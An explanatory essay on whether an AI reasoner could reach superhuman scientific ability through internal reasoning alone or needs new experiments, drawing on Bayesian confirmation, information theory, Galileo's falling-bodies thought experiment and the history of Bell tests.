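# Whether superhuman capability needs external experiment or can come from internal verification

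## What it means to check an idea from inside or against the world

Internal verification and external experiment are two ways of finding out whether an idea is right. Internal verification is any check that needs no new observation of the world. It can use a proof, the fixed rules of a game, a search for contradictions, or just the reasoner's own judgement of the result. A mathematician who goes through a proof line by line is verifying internally. An external experiment is a new observation or intervention whose outcome the reasoner does not control and could not have computed. A doctor who gives a drug to half of a group of patients and a placebo to the rest is running an external experiment. An astronomer who points a telescope at an unexamined patch of sky is also running one, in this broad sense.

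The distinction matters more than it used to because AI systems have now proved theorems that human mathematicians had long failed to prove. Mathematics is a formal domain, meaning that stated rules fully settle whether a result is correct, so a computer can check it. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) asks what would limit science if AI overtook people in quality, speed and cost at almost all research that can be done on a computer. Mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science can be done entirely by computation. Physics, biology and medicine are empirical domains, where the correctness of a claim depends on how the world is. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) defines scientific reasoning by its openness to being proved wrong by nature. Whether AI can get as far in these fields as it has in mathematics is disputed.

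### Recorded data and simulation

Scientists often re-analyze recorded data, which falls between pure thought and a new experiment. Re-analysis can only use what the original observers kept. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and its selection systems have microseconds to pick out the ones that look interesting. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) points out that data collection is largely irreversible and that no later analysis can recover what the detector failed to capture. A far better physicist, human or artificial, could find new things only in the collisions that were stored.

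Simulation is a computed stand-in for part of the world, and it is only as accurate as the laws and data people build into it. Particle physicists depend on it heavily. Grosso and colleagues report that a full simulation of one collision in a detector takes one to ten seconds, and that a thorough analysis may need one to ten billion of them. That would take a single processor about 30 to 3,000 years. If the physics or the description of the detector is wrong, the error carries through the whole analysis and can lead to a false discovery.

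Simulation is more reliable for rejecting plans than for approving them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about robot laboratories, where a simulation can show that a robot arm cannot make a movement or that a process would probably exceed the equipment's limits. Simulation can rule out many bad versions of an experiment, but it cannot establish that the experiment will work.

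### Three separate questions

Arguments about how much an AI system could learn by thinking tend to run three questions together:

- whether anyone can know a given fact at all without new data
- how much the data already on record settle
- how far waiting for trials slows progress.

A shopping bill shows the difference between checking an idea from inside and checking it against the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* opens with a textbook example in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Anyone who knows these facts can work out that the shopper did not buy six oranges. If the shopper bought at least one of each fruit, arithmetic also narrows the purchase to four possibilities, from eight apples and one orange to two apples and four oranges. No amount of intelligence could narrow it further from the bill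 alone. Counting the fruit would settle the matter, because the four possible baskets hold nine, eight, seven and six pieces.

The time experiments take is a different kind of limit. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72, which makes the trip only two and a half times as fast. No vehicle could bring it under an hour, because the shopping itself takes that long. Similarly, faster thinking speeds up research only until the experiments take up most of the time.

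Whether a question needs new information is separate from how long that information would take to collect. The number of oranges can't be worked out from the bill, but finding it out takes seconds. Other facts may already be in records that nobody has analysed properly, so a long trial to establish them would be a waste.

### Why thinking cannot break a tie

The central argument for experiment is easiest to see with numbers. Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly a reasoner ought to believe things as evidence comes in, has a simple rule for comparing two theories, A and B, after an observation E:

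odds of A against B after E = odds before E × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

Suppose A and B start at even odds and predict all the existing data equally well. The fraction on the right is then 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however long the reasoner goes over the same data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the general principle that someone who is twice as confident in one possibility as in another should remain so after learning something that holds in both.

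The reasoner now checks whether an event E occurs, which has probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. The odds move to 9 to 1 in favour of A if E occurs, and to 9 to 1 in favour of B if it doesn't. If E occurs, a second, independent observation that favours A equally strongly would raise the odds to 81 to 1.

The reasoner can work out beforehand how confident it would be in A if it saw E and if it didn't, but it can't tell which will happen. If it starts out 50 per cent confident in A, the chance of seeing E is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. It is therefore equally likely to end up 90 per cent or 10 per cent confident in A, and the average is still 50 per cent.

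Philosophers call it underdetermination when the available data fit two or more incompatible theories. This is common in research. If children who play violent video games are more aggressive in the playground, the games may cause the aggression, or aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may cause both. More records of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, but an experiment that changed how much some children played could. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, makes this a general objection to learning from stored data, arguing that a learner must interact with the world, or with a reliable causal model of it, to find out what happens when somebody deliberately disturbs a system.

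Some ties between theories that make the same predictions may be permanent. Newton's mechanics gives the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity, so no measurement could decide between the two. In such a case, experiment is no more useful than thought. Most ties that trouble working scientists are temporary. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that we should expect this, because new instruments and background knowledge keep changing which theories make the same predictions.

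The example depends on its assumptions, and each leaves room for reasoning to help. One is that the odds start even. Laudan and Leplin also held that two theories with identical predictions can deserve different degrees of belief, for instance because only one follows from a broader theory that is well supported elsewhere. A careful reasoner might notice this and start at 5 to 1. But Bayesians disagree about how far reason alone determines the starting odds, and once the reasoner has accounted for all such considerations, the odds stay at 5 to 1, just as they stayed at 1 to 1.

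The example also assumes that A and B are the only candidates. Abduction, or proposing a new explanation, can make existing theories less probable without any new data. If someone gives two theories weights of 1 and 2, then thinks of a third that deserves a weight of 3, the weaker old theory's share of the total drops from a third to a sixth.

The 0.9 and 0.1 never depend on one theory alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem illustrated this with Foucault's nineteenth-century test of whether light travels faster in air or in water. The particle theory of light predicted that it would be faster in water, but the test showed that it was faster in air. Duhem argued that the mistake might be in an assumption about how water acts on the particles, rather than in the idea that light is made of particles. Someone still has to reason about whether an observation counts against the theory or against another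 assumption behind the prediction.

### When calculation alone moves the odds

The reasoner described so far knows exactly what each theory predicts. Real scientists usually don't, so thinking can change the odds they give a theory even without new data.

The difficulty first came up as a puzzle for Bayesians. The philosopher Clark Glymour observed that scientists often support new theories with facts that everyone already knew, as Einstein did with an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. But if e is already known, its probability is 1, and its probability given the theory T is 1 as well. Bayes' rule then gives

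P(T given e) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

and old evidence apparently can never support a new theory. Glymour regarded this as absurd. It is now called the problem of old evidence.

Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, traced the problem of old evidence to a hidden idealisation. The standard theory describes a logically omniscient reasoner, one that immediately sees every consequence of every theory it considers. Such a reasoner could never discover later that a theory explains an old fact, as people can. On Garber's account, discovering a logical or mathematical link between the theory and the fact is what raises people's confidence in the theory. Garber added that it should be no more irrational not to know the smallest prime above one million than not to know the number of volumes in the Library of Congress. A short calculation gives the prime,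 1,000,003, but to find the number of volumes, somebody has to count them or consult a person who has.

Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that A and B are at even odds, and that nobody has yet tried to derive a certain decades-old measurement from A. If A is true, the reasoner gives the derivation a 0.9 chance of matching the measured value, since a simplification might introduce an error. If A is false, a match would be a coincidence, with a chance of 0.1. The reasoner does the derivation and gets a match, which moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favor of A without any new measurement. A clear mismatch would have moved them to 1 to 9.

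Garber added the condition that a theory gains no support from fitting a fact if its inventor built it to fit that fact and knew from the start that it would. Bas van Fraassen argued that Garber's approach contradicts itself, since the rules of probability seem to require certainty about logical truths while Garber's solution requires doubt about them. His objection concerns how to model Einstein's gain in confidence, and hardly affects the judgement that the gain was reasonable.

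So a reasoner can learn about the world without new observations, but only up to a point. Once it has derived everything that A and B imply about every measurement on record, reasoning alone cannot break any tie that remains between them.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory gives this limit an exact form. Let X be some fact about the world, Y all the data on record, and Z anything that a reasoner computes from Y, whether a summary, a trained model or a century of argument. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality is then

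I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing data cannot yield more information about a fact than the data already contained, even if the processing involves random choices. The result depends on the fact only through the data, so it tells someone who already has the data nothing more about the fact.

In the example with two equally likely theories, identifying the true one takes one bit of information. The existing data carry zero bits about which is true, so anything computed from them also carries zero. The new observation, with its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, carries about 0.53 bits. Y has to include all the reasoner's background knowledge as well as the dataset. A simulation, for example, draws on the old experiments that established its laws, though it may seem to create facts from nothing.

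Duraisamy reaches a similar conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorems and from the idea that the outcome of some processes can be found only by running them. The inequality seems a firmer basis, because Gödel's theorems concern what formal systems can prove, while the problem with the shopping bill is that it does not contain the answer.

Taken alone, however, the inequality would make most thinking look worthless, including mathematics. People learn from proofs, but a proof conveys zero bits in classical information theory, because the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who is never uncertain about what follows from the axioms.

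*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Its example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the classical sense, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because a reasoner with infinite time could decrypt them, but to anyone else they are noise. The paper therefore fixes a set V of prediction methods that a reasoner can use, and defines usable information as how much seeing the data improves the best prediction available within V. For a reader of ordinary text, the encrypted messages have almost no usable information. Decrypting them increases it, so computation can create usable information.

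*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) describes this increase in usable information as a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality still holds for mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity.

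Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and ask how much structure a reasoner with limited time can find in data. They consider every program P that can model the data within a time limit, and pick the one that minimises

length of P + expected number of bits needed to encode the data using P

Epiplexity is the length of the winning program, and it measures the structure that the reasoner can extract. The remaining bits look random to the reasoner.

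One test of the idea used cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from a random start. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned the simple pattern, and there was little structure to extract. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the output was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power and extracted a great deal of structure. All three rules are about equally short, so the structure in rule 54 came from running it, much as AI systems have obtained new proofs from axioms that fit on a page.

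Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task. A second limit matters more for science, which is that a model trained on rule 54 learns only what follows from that rule. Whether anything in nature obeys the rule is a contingent fact, and the original inequality applies in full to such facts. Computation can extract more from observations we already have, but it can't replace observations that nobody has made.

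### Two opposed positions

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently intelligent reasoner can replace many experiments with thought, because earlier observations often contain the answer. They accept that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results, but expect the waiting to slow such minds down much less than most people imagine.

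Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that for most tasks, the data an AI system would need do not exist, and that neither simulation nor more efficient learning can make up for their absence. Reed thinks such data can come only from slow and expensive contact with the real world, so superhuman ability outside fields like coding will have to wait until companies have deployed AI across the economy.

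## Galileo's falling bodies and what thought experiments can establish

A thought experiment uses reasoning about an imagined situation to reach a conclusion about the real world. The best-known example in physics is Galileo's argument, in *Two New Sciences* (1638), that heavy bodies do not fall faster than light ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the puzzle such arguments raise. Galileo seems to have learned something about nature without new data, and it isn't obvious where the information came from. Philosophers have offered several answers, which imply very different things about how much a reasoner could learn by thought alone.

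### The argument

Aristotle, as Galileo presented the view, held that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights. Galileo's reply has four steps:

1. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a small one, half as heavy, at a speed of 4.
2. Tie them together. The small stone should hold the large one back, and the large stone should pull the small one along, so the pair should fall at a speed somewhere between 4 and 8.
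3. But the pair weighs one and a half times as much as the large stone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall at 12.
4. It can't do both, so the rule is wrong.

Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed. The philosopher James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks it unlikely that Galileo ever dropped balls from the Leaning Tower of Pisa to check. The result would not have matched his conclusion, because in air a cannon ball lands before a musket ball released at the same moment.

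### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four assumptions, and Galileo did not spell them all out:

- weight alone fixes the speed at which a body falls
- tying a fast body to a slow one gives a speed between the two
- the tied pair counts as a single body
- the weights of the two stones add up.

*Parts of Falling Objects* (2020) puts the argument into formal logic using a principle Galileo never stated. It also examines a version based on the second assumption, taken from the philosophers David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg.

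Given all four assumptions, the argument is valid, and it proves both that Aristotle was wrong and that bodies whose weights are in a whole-number ratio, such as 3 to 2, fall equally fast. Write v(w) for the speed of a body of weight w. Two equal stones fall at the same speed, and when tied together they must fall at a speed between their separate speeds, so v(2w) = v(w). Tying on a third equal stone changes nothing, so v(3w) = v(w), and so on. Any two weights in a whole-number ratio are multiples of some smaller weight, so they must have the same speed. If speed never jumps as weight changes, the same holds for all weights.

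But the assumptions are claims about the world, and logic doesn't guarantee them, as Atkinson and Peijnenburg, among other critics, have argued. In some real cases, heavier bodies do fall faster. When two balls of the same size sink slowly through thick syrup, the syrup resists each ball in proportion to its speed, so each settles at a speed proportional to its weight in the syrup, much as Aristotle's rule requires. Suppose the balls weigh 8 and 4 units in the syrup and sink at speeds of 8 and 4. Tied together with a long string, they have a combined weight of 12 but twice the resistance, so they sink at 6, which is between 4 and 8, and there is no contradiction. The first assumption fails because speed depends on resistance as well as weight.

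Even in a vacuum, the second assumption is not exactly true. A falling body pulls the Earth up towards it, and a heavier body pulls harder, so two balls dropped together hit the ground very slightly sooner than either would alone. For a six-kilogram cannonball, the effect is about one part in a trillion trillion.

Galileo had an answer to the syrup objection. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, points out that Galileo limited the argument to heavy, compact bodies of the same material in a thin medium, and that most later discussions omit this restriction. The tied stones were only the first step in a longer argument that also dealt with the medium's resistance. Camilleri (2015) complains more generally that philosophers have analysed Galileo's thought experiments closely while ignoring what he used them for. A defender can also dismiss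 the falling body's pull on the Earth as negligible. These replies are fair, but they depend on knowing which complications are small, which we learn from observation.

The restriction to one material also matters because the argument fits a false theory of fall as well as the true one. Galileo had already used it in the 1590s, as El Skaf recounts, to defend a theory on which speed in a void depends on density, so lead should fall faster than wood. The tied stones can't refute this, because lead tied to wood has an intermediate density and should fall at an intermediate speed. Galileo therefore could not have chosen between the two theories by thinking about tied stones. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, doubts both that the argument refutes Aristotle and that it could establish Galileo's own law. The second doubt is more serious, since keeping Aristotle's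 rule, read literally as a rule about weight alone, means giving up one of the other three assumptions.

Brown accepts that the conclusion is not a truth of logic. Galileo's argument would not refute a theory that red things fall faster than blue things, because tying two red things together doesn't make anything redder. But Brown is impressed that it works against any theory on which speed increases with a quantity that adds up when bodies join, such as volume or height. Brown leaves readers to decide whether it would also refute the "fifth force", a proposed correction to gravity under which bodies of different chemical composition would fall at slightly different rates. It would not, for the same reason that it does not refute the density theory, so physicists had to look for that force by experiment.

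### Norton: thought experiments are arguments

The philosopher of science John Norton gives the most deflationary account in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*. He argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. Its premises come from experience, whether or not anyone states them, and its conclusion follows by deduction or induction. On this view, the vivid details don't affect how well the premises support the conclusion, so Galileo's argument would be just as strong if he had imagined a brick and a pebble.

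Norton's main reason is that pure thought can only transform what people already know. His other reason is that he has managed to rewrite every scientific thought experiment examined so far as an argument. In *On Thought Experiments*, Norton (2004) draws a comparison with an oracle that claims mysterious powers. Nobody would believe in those powers if the oracle only predicted things that people could have inferred from ordinary experience.

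On this view, a reasoner with no new data can learn only what follows from what it already knows, but that could still be a lot. People had enough experience to supply Galileo's premises long before anyone put them together, and a reasoner that was better at finding consequences might find many more such arguments. But a conclusion is only as reliable as its premises. In the syrup example, a false premise leads to a false conclusion, however careful the reasoning.

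Michael Stuart's *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) argues that Norton's account fails by its own empiricist standards, under which a thought experiment's logical form can never deeply justify it. This objection is a problem for Norton's explanation of why good thought experiments deserve trust, but it doesn't give a reasoner any new source of information.

### Brown: some thought experiments reveal laws

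Brown thinks that a few thought experiments, including Galileo's, give us a priori knowledge of nature, meaning knowledge that does not rest on the senses. He points out that the move from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's used no new data, and that the result isn't a logical truth.

Brown's explanation of how this could happen borrows from the philosophy of mathematics. The logician Kurt Gödel held that mathematical objects are abstract and exist independently of anyone's thoughts, and that people have something like perception of them. Some philosophers hold that laws of nature are abstract too, because they are relations between properties and not just regularities in what happens. Brown argues that if people can perceive mathematical objects, they may also be able to perceive laws of nature, and that a thought experiment could prompt this perception.

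This would let a reasoner learn laws that don't follow from anything on record, without new empirical data. It would not break the data processing inequality, since perceiving a law would count as extra data. But nobody knows how such perception would work, so we can't tell whether a machine could have it or whether more intelligence would bring more of it. Even if Brown is right, the benefit might be small. Häggqvist (2007), in *The A Priori Thesis*, objects that the account covers only a tiny class of thought experiments and so leaves the general puzzle mostly unsolved.

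Galileo's case does not seem to need this kind of perception. The generality that Brown finds striking comes from the algebra. The derivation above used only one property of weight, that it adds up, so the same reasoning works for volume or height.

Brown also argues against Norton without relying on abstract objects. Even if Norton can rewrite every thought experiment as an argument, that doesn't show that people were using the argument. Similarly, even if someone showed that the person we judge to be bigger always contains more molecules, we would still be judging size by looking. Brown has shown audiences of mathematicians a picture of stacked squares that makes it obvious that 1 + 2 + ... + n = n²/2 + n/2. About half said they could see the standard proof in it, and the other half insisted they couldn't.

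Brown's most ambitious example is Christopher Freiling's argument against the continuum hypothesis, the conjecture that no size of infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. If it is true, the points between 0 and 1 can be ordered so that each has only countably many points before it, meaning no more than there are whole numbers. If two darts are then thrown at random at the line, one must land in the countable set of points that come before the other dart's point. But a random dart has zero probability of landing in any given countable set, so an event of zero probability would happen every time. Freiling concluded that the hypothesis is false.

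Brown thinks the argument must rely on an intuition, since that conclusion can't be deduced from the accepted axioms, but acknowledges that only a minority of mathematicians accept the argument. Norton replies that it is an ordinary but faulty argument by analogy with real dartboards. Once the first point is fixed, randomness makes it almost certain that the second will not come before it. The first must then come before the second, and the same appeal to randomness can't rule this out.

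Fehige and Stuart (2014), in *Introduction*, report that neither Brown nor Norton has persuaded most philosophers.

### Opposed thought experiments

Norton proposes a test for any account of thought experiments. Sometimes two equally persuasive thought experiments support opposite results, and a good account should explain what went wrong in the one that failed.

One of Norton's pairs of opposing thought experiments concerns a helicopter rotor. If the rotor pushes a mass m of air downwards each second at speed v, the lift is mv. Doubling the rotor's radius gives it four times the area, so at the same rate of rotation it moves 4m of air at speed v. Halving the rate of rotation then halves both the mass and the speed of the air, which leaves 2m moving at v/2, and the lift is mv again. Repeating these two steps forever gives an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces lift.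 The second thought experiment starts with a rotor that isn't turning. It produces no lift, and doubling its size doesn't change that, so an infinitely large one produces none either.

According to Norton, the first argument falsely assumes that endless doubling leads to a physically possible system. Lift requires moving air, and in the limit no air moves.

Brown replies to such pairs that eyesight is sometimes wrong too, and nobody concludes that all seeing is illusion. He adds that people reasonably trusted their eyes long before anyone understood how vision works. Norton accepts that last point but thinks the comparison fails on reliability. Everyone quickly learns the conditions in which sight fails, such as dim light or long distance, but no one has a similar list for the perception of laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Brown co-wrote, suggests that people could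 draw one up, since someone drunk or distracted would probably be bad at perceiving laws. That answer seems weak, because a sober and attentive person can find both rotor arguments convincing and will discover the mistake only by checking the premises.

Checking premises can take centuries, though. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite by imagining a spear thrown at its edge. If the spear flew on, that wasn't the edge, and if it bounced back, something beyond the edge had stopped it. His unstated premise, that a finite space must have an edge, is false because space could curve round on itself as a circle does. Thinking was enough to expose this mistake once mathematicians had conceived of such spaces, but it could not reveal whether the actual universe is finite.

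### Kuhn and Gendler: changing concepts

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that thought experiments work by showing people that their concepts conflict. In one of his examples, also from Galileo, one ball is dropped straight down and another slides down a smooth slope from the same height. The dropped ball reaches the bottom first, so it seems faster. But without friction, both balls are moving at the same speed when they reach the bottom. Aristotelians had a single concept of speed where they needed two, average speed and speed at an instant.

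On Kuhn's account, a reasoner with no new data can discover that its picture of the world is inconsistent, and may come up with a better one. This can start a scientific revolution. But consistency is a weak test of the replacement. Galileo's density theory avoided the conflict in Aristotle's rule but was still false.

Tamar Szabó Gendler's *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998) makes the stronger claim that reasoning about particular imagined things can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information would not. An Aristotelian could escape the contradiction by denying the third assumption and insisting that two tied stones are not one body. This is logically possible, but the stones would then have to speed up suddenly once the string bound them tightly enough to make them one, and hardly anyone who pictures this can believe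 it. On Gendler's view, imagining the case brings out expectations that the reader never held as explicit premises. A reasoner could therefore learn more from past experience than its explicit beliefs contain.

Norton agrees that thought experiments can change concepts but says that arguments can do this too. Bertrand Russell's paradox, for example, refuted the idea that every property defines a set. Norton also doubts that an imagined scene is a good guide to which assumption to give up, and gives an example in which it strongly suggests the wrong one. In the example, a rod has been cut out of a metal plate, leaving a slot that it fits exactly. In space, the rod glides at an angle towards the slot, staying parallel to it. Special relativity implies that moving objects shrink in the direction of motion. For someone on the plate, the rod is moving, so it shrinks and passes through easily.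 For someone on the rod, the slot moves and shrinks, so the rod can't get through.

The shrinking is real, but most people react by rejecting it. Their mistake is to assume that the rod and slot are parallel from both points of view. From the rod's point of view, they are tilted relative to each other, which lets the longer rod through the shorter slot. The example shows that a strong sense of which belief to give up is not enough, and that a reasoner needs some independent way to check it. Gendler could still be right about Galileo, whose readers did give up the right assumption.

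### Mental models and stored experience

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely supported account of how thought experiments work is that people build a mental model of the situation and run it. Nancy Nersessian, a leading advocate, thinks that manipulating such a model can reveal things that applying logical rules to sentences would not. Rachel Cooper's *Thought Experiments* gives a version in which the imagined situation is possible if the thinker can build a consistent model of it, and impossible if no one can. But a reasoner with no new data needs to know which of the possible situations is actual, and consistency can't establish that.

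Mental models can also be wrong. Norton describes imagining an electric motor that drives a generator, which in turn powers the motor, with a meter showing electricity left over. Such a machine is easy to picture but would violate the conservation of energy. Norton allows that mental models may be reliable when their structure matches the world, but thinks that using them is then a kind of logic with facts built into it. A mental model, like a computer simulation, can be only as accurate as its builder's knowledge.

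The physicist Ernst Mach traced that knowledge to experience. He thought that people pick up a large store of "instinctive knowledge" from living in the world, and that thought experiments draw on it. One of his favourite examples was Simon Stevin's chain, which hangs over a frictionless wedge with one steep side and one shallow side. It is hard to guess whether the chain will slide. Stevin joined its ends with extra links that hang below the wedge. These links hang symmetrically and pull equally on both sides, so if the chain slid at all, it would go round forever. Everyone knows from experience that this doesn't happen, so the chain must be in balance. The weight of chain on each side is proportional to the length of that side, which gives the precise law that two weights on the slopes balance when they are in the same ratio as the lengths of the slopes.

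Stevin established a lot without new observations, but he relied on many old ones. On Mach's view, a reasoner that had never had contact with the world, directly or through others' records, would have nothing to draw on. Some researchers argue on related grounds that language models lack the bodily basis for thought experiments.

Stored experience can also mislead. Anyone who has watched leaves and stones fall has good reason to expect heavy things to fall faster, so the same experience that supplied Galileo's premises also supported Aristotle's rule. Mach believed some thought experiments are so convincing that performing them seems unnecessary, but he regarded a real experiment as the natural next step.

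## Einstein, Bohr and Bell: a dispute narrowed by argument and settled by measurement

In the best-known case from quantum physics, it took 37 years to get from a thought experiment to a real one, the step Mach considered natural. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen used an imagined measurement on two distant particles to argue that quantum mechanics leaves something out. Niels Bohr disagreed, and neither side could show that the other was wrong. In 1964 John Bell proved that an experiment could test the assumption behind Einstein's view, and in 1972 two physicists in California published the first convincing test.

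### The 1935 argument and Bohr's reply

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, from which physicists calculate the probability of each measurement result. No wave function gives a particle both an exact position and an exact momentum. Bohr had explained this by saying that a measurement always disturbs the particle uncontrollably.

Einstein and his colleagues described a way to measure a particle without touching it. Two particles interact and fly apart, with their momenta adding up to zero and their positions linked. A physicist who measures the near particle's momentum as p knows that the far one's is −p. By measuring the near particle's position instead, the physicist could have learned the far one's position. The argument assumes locality, meaning that measuring the near particle can't immediately change the real state of the far one. The far particle must then have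 had both an exact position and an exact momentum all along. No wave function specifies both, so Einstein and his colleagues concluded that quantum mechanics is incomplete.

Podolsky wrote the paper, and Einstein complained that its formalism obscured the main point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument in Quantum Theory* sets out a simpler version, using only position, that Einstein gave in a letter that June. If locality holds and measuring the near particle reveals the far one's position, the far particle already had that position, but the wave function did not include it. Einstein concluded that physicists must give up either the claim that the wave function is a complete description or the claim that the real states of distant objects are independent of each other.

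Bohr conceded that measuring the near particle does not mechanically disturb the far one, but he thought the measurement influenced "the very conditions which define the possible types of predictions" about the far one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, this blocks Einstein's argument only if those conditions are part of the far particle's reality, and in that case a measurement changes reality at a distance. Bohr elsewhere called that kind of influence incomprehensible. In 1949 he admitted that he had expressed himself badly.

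Many physicists saw no need to pursue the matter because John von Neumann had apparently proved in 1932 that quantum mechanics rules out hidden variables, which are properties missing from the wave function that would fix measurement results in advance. Garisto (2025), in *Quantum Milestones, 1964*, explains that von Neumann's mathematics was sound but that he wrongly assumed hidden variables must obey the rules of quantum mechanics. David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, and Bell later identified the false assumption. Checking each step of the proof would not have exposed the mistake, because it was in a premise. Meanwhile, the wider argument about quantum theory "just petered out" without reaching a conclusion (Greenstein, 2019).

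### Bell's theorem

Later versions of the thought experiment replaced position and momentum with simpler measurements with only two possible results. In one version, a polariser set at some angle sorts each photon into one of two channels, labelled +1 and −1. Quantum mechanics predicts that certain pairs of photons, called entangled pairs, will always give matching results when their polarisers are at the same angle, although each result looks random by itself.

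In *Testing Bell's Inequalities*, Aspect (1991) compares this to identical twins who either both have a disease or both lack it. Biologists would conclude that the twins share a gene. Similarly, it seems natural to suppose that the two photons leave their source with shared instructions for how to respond to each angle. These instructions would be hidden variables.

Bell (1964), in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, asked whether shared instructions could reproduce every prediction of quantum mechanics. For pairs of particles with opposite spins, he wrote down a simple set of instructions that exactly reproduces the quantum predictions when the two measuring magnets are parallel or at right angles. But at 45 degrees the instructions give a correlation of −0.5, whereas quantum mechanics gives −0.71. Bell proved that no set of instructions can reproduce all the quantum predictions, provided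 that the result on one side does not depend on the setting on the other.

In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt turned the theorem into a form that real equipment could test, now known by their initials as CHSH. The polariser on the left has two possible settings, a and a′, and the one on the right has b and b′. The correlation E(a,b) is the average product of the two results. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if they agree half the time. The experimenters measure four correlations and combine them:

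S = E(a,b) − E(a,b′) + E(a′,b) + E(a′,b′)

To see why shared instructions can't make S greater than 2, consider a single pair of photons. Let A and A′ be the left photon's instructed results for its two settings, and B and B′ the right photon's. Each is either +1 or −1. By locality, A is the same number whether the polariser on the right is at b or b′. For this pair, the four products therefore combine to

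AB − AB′ + A′B + A′B′ = A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′)

If B and B′ are equal, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 2 or −2 and the second is 0. Either way the total is 2 or −2, so S, its average over many pairs, can't be more than 2. This limit holds even if the instructions vary at random from pair to pair, because S is still an average of 2s and −2s.

An experimenter can test only one combination of settings on each pair. But if the settings are chosen independently of the instructions, each of the four correlations comes from a fair sample of all the pairs, and the limit still applies.

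Quantum mechanics predicts that E is the cosine of twice the angle between the polarisers. If a, b, a′ and b′ are at 0, 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees, three of the combinations are 22.5 degrees apart and have a correlation of cos 45° = 0.707. The fourth, a with b′, is 67.5 degrees apart and has a correlation of −0.707. The formula for S subtracts this last correlation, so S = 4 × 0.707 = 2√2, or about 2.83. Shared instructions can give the desired result (agreement for the three close combinations, disagreement for the wide one) in at most 75 per cent of cases on average, while quantum mechanics predicts about 85 per cent.

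Computers have since checked this mathematics. *The Clauser-Horne-Shimony-Holt inequality and Tsirelson's inequality*, an entry in the mathlib library of proofs, proves both the limit of 2 and the limit of 2√2 that applies in quantum mechanics. The library is written for Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. *The CHSH inequality* (Echenim, Mhalla and Mori, 2023) does similar work in another proof assistant. A proof assistant can accept both limits because each follows from its own assumptions, but it can't determine which assumptions are true of photons.

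### The measurements

Existing data could not settle the question either. In *Proposed Experiment to Test Local Hidden-Variable Theories*, Clauser (1969) examined two earlier experiments on entangled photons and found that neither had tested for local hidden variables. Shimony had also searched the literature and decided that a new experiment was needed.

Freedman and Clauser (1972), in *Experimental Test of Local Hidden-Variable Theories*, used pairs of photons from calcium atoms and collected about 200 hours of data. They tested a simpler limit than the one on S. They measured how often both photons passed through their polarisers, as a fraction of the rate with the polarisers removed. Under local hidden variables, the fractions at angles of 22.5 and 67.5 degrees between the polarisers could differ by at most 0.25. The measured fractions were 0.400 and 0.100, a difference of 0.300, which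 exceeded the limit by 0.050 ± 0.008 and agreed with quantum mechanics.

At first it was unclear whether the experiment had worked. According to AIP's *Entanglement and experiment, part 2* (2026), a history based on interviews with the physicists, Holt ran a test at Harvard that contradicted quantum mechanics. Clauser then ran a test with Holt's design, and the result agreed with quantum mechanics.

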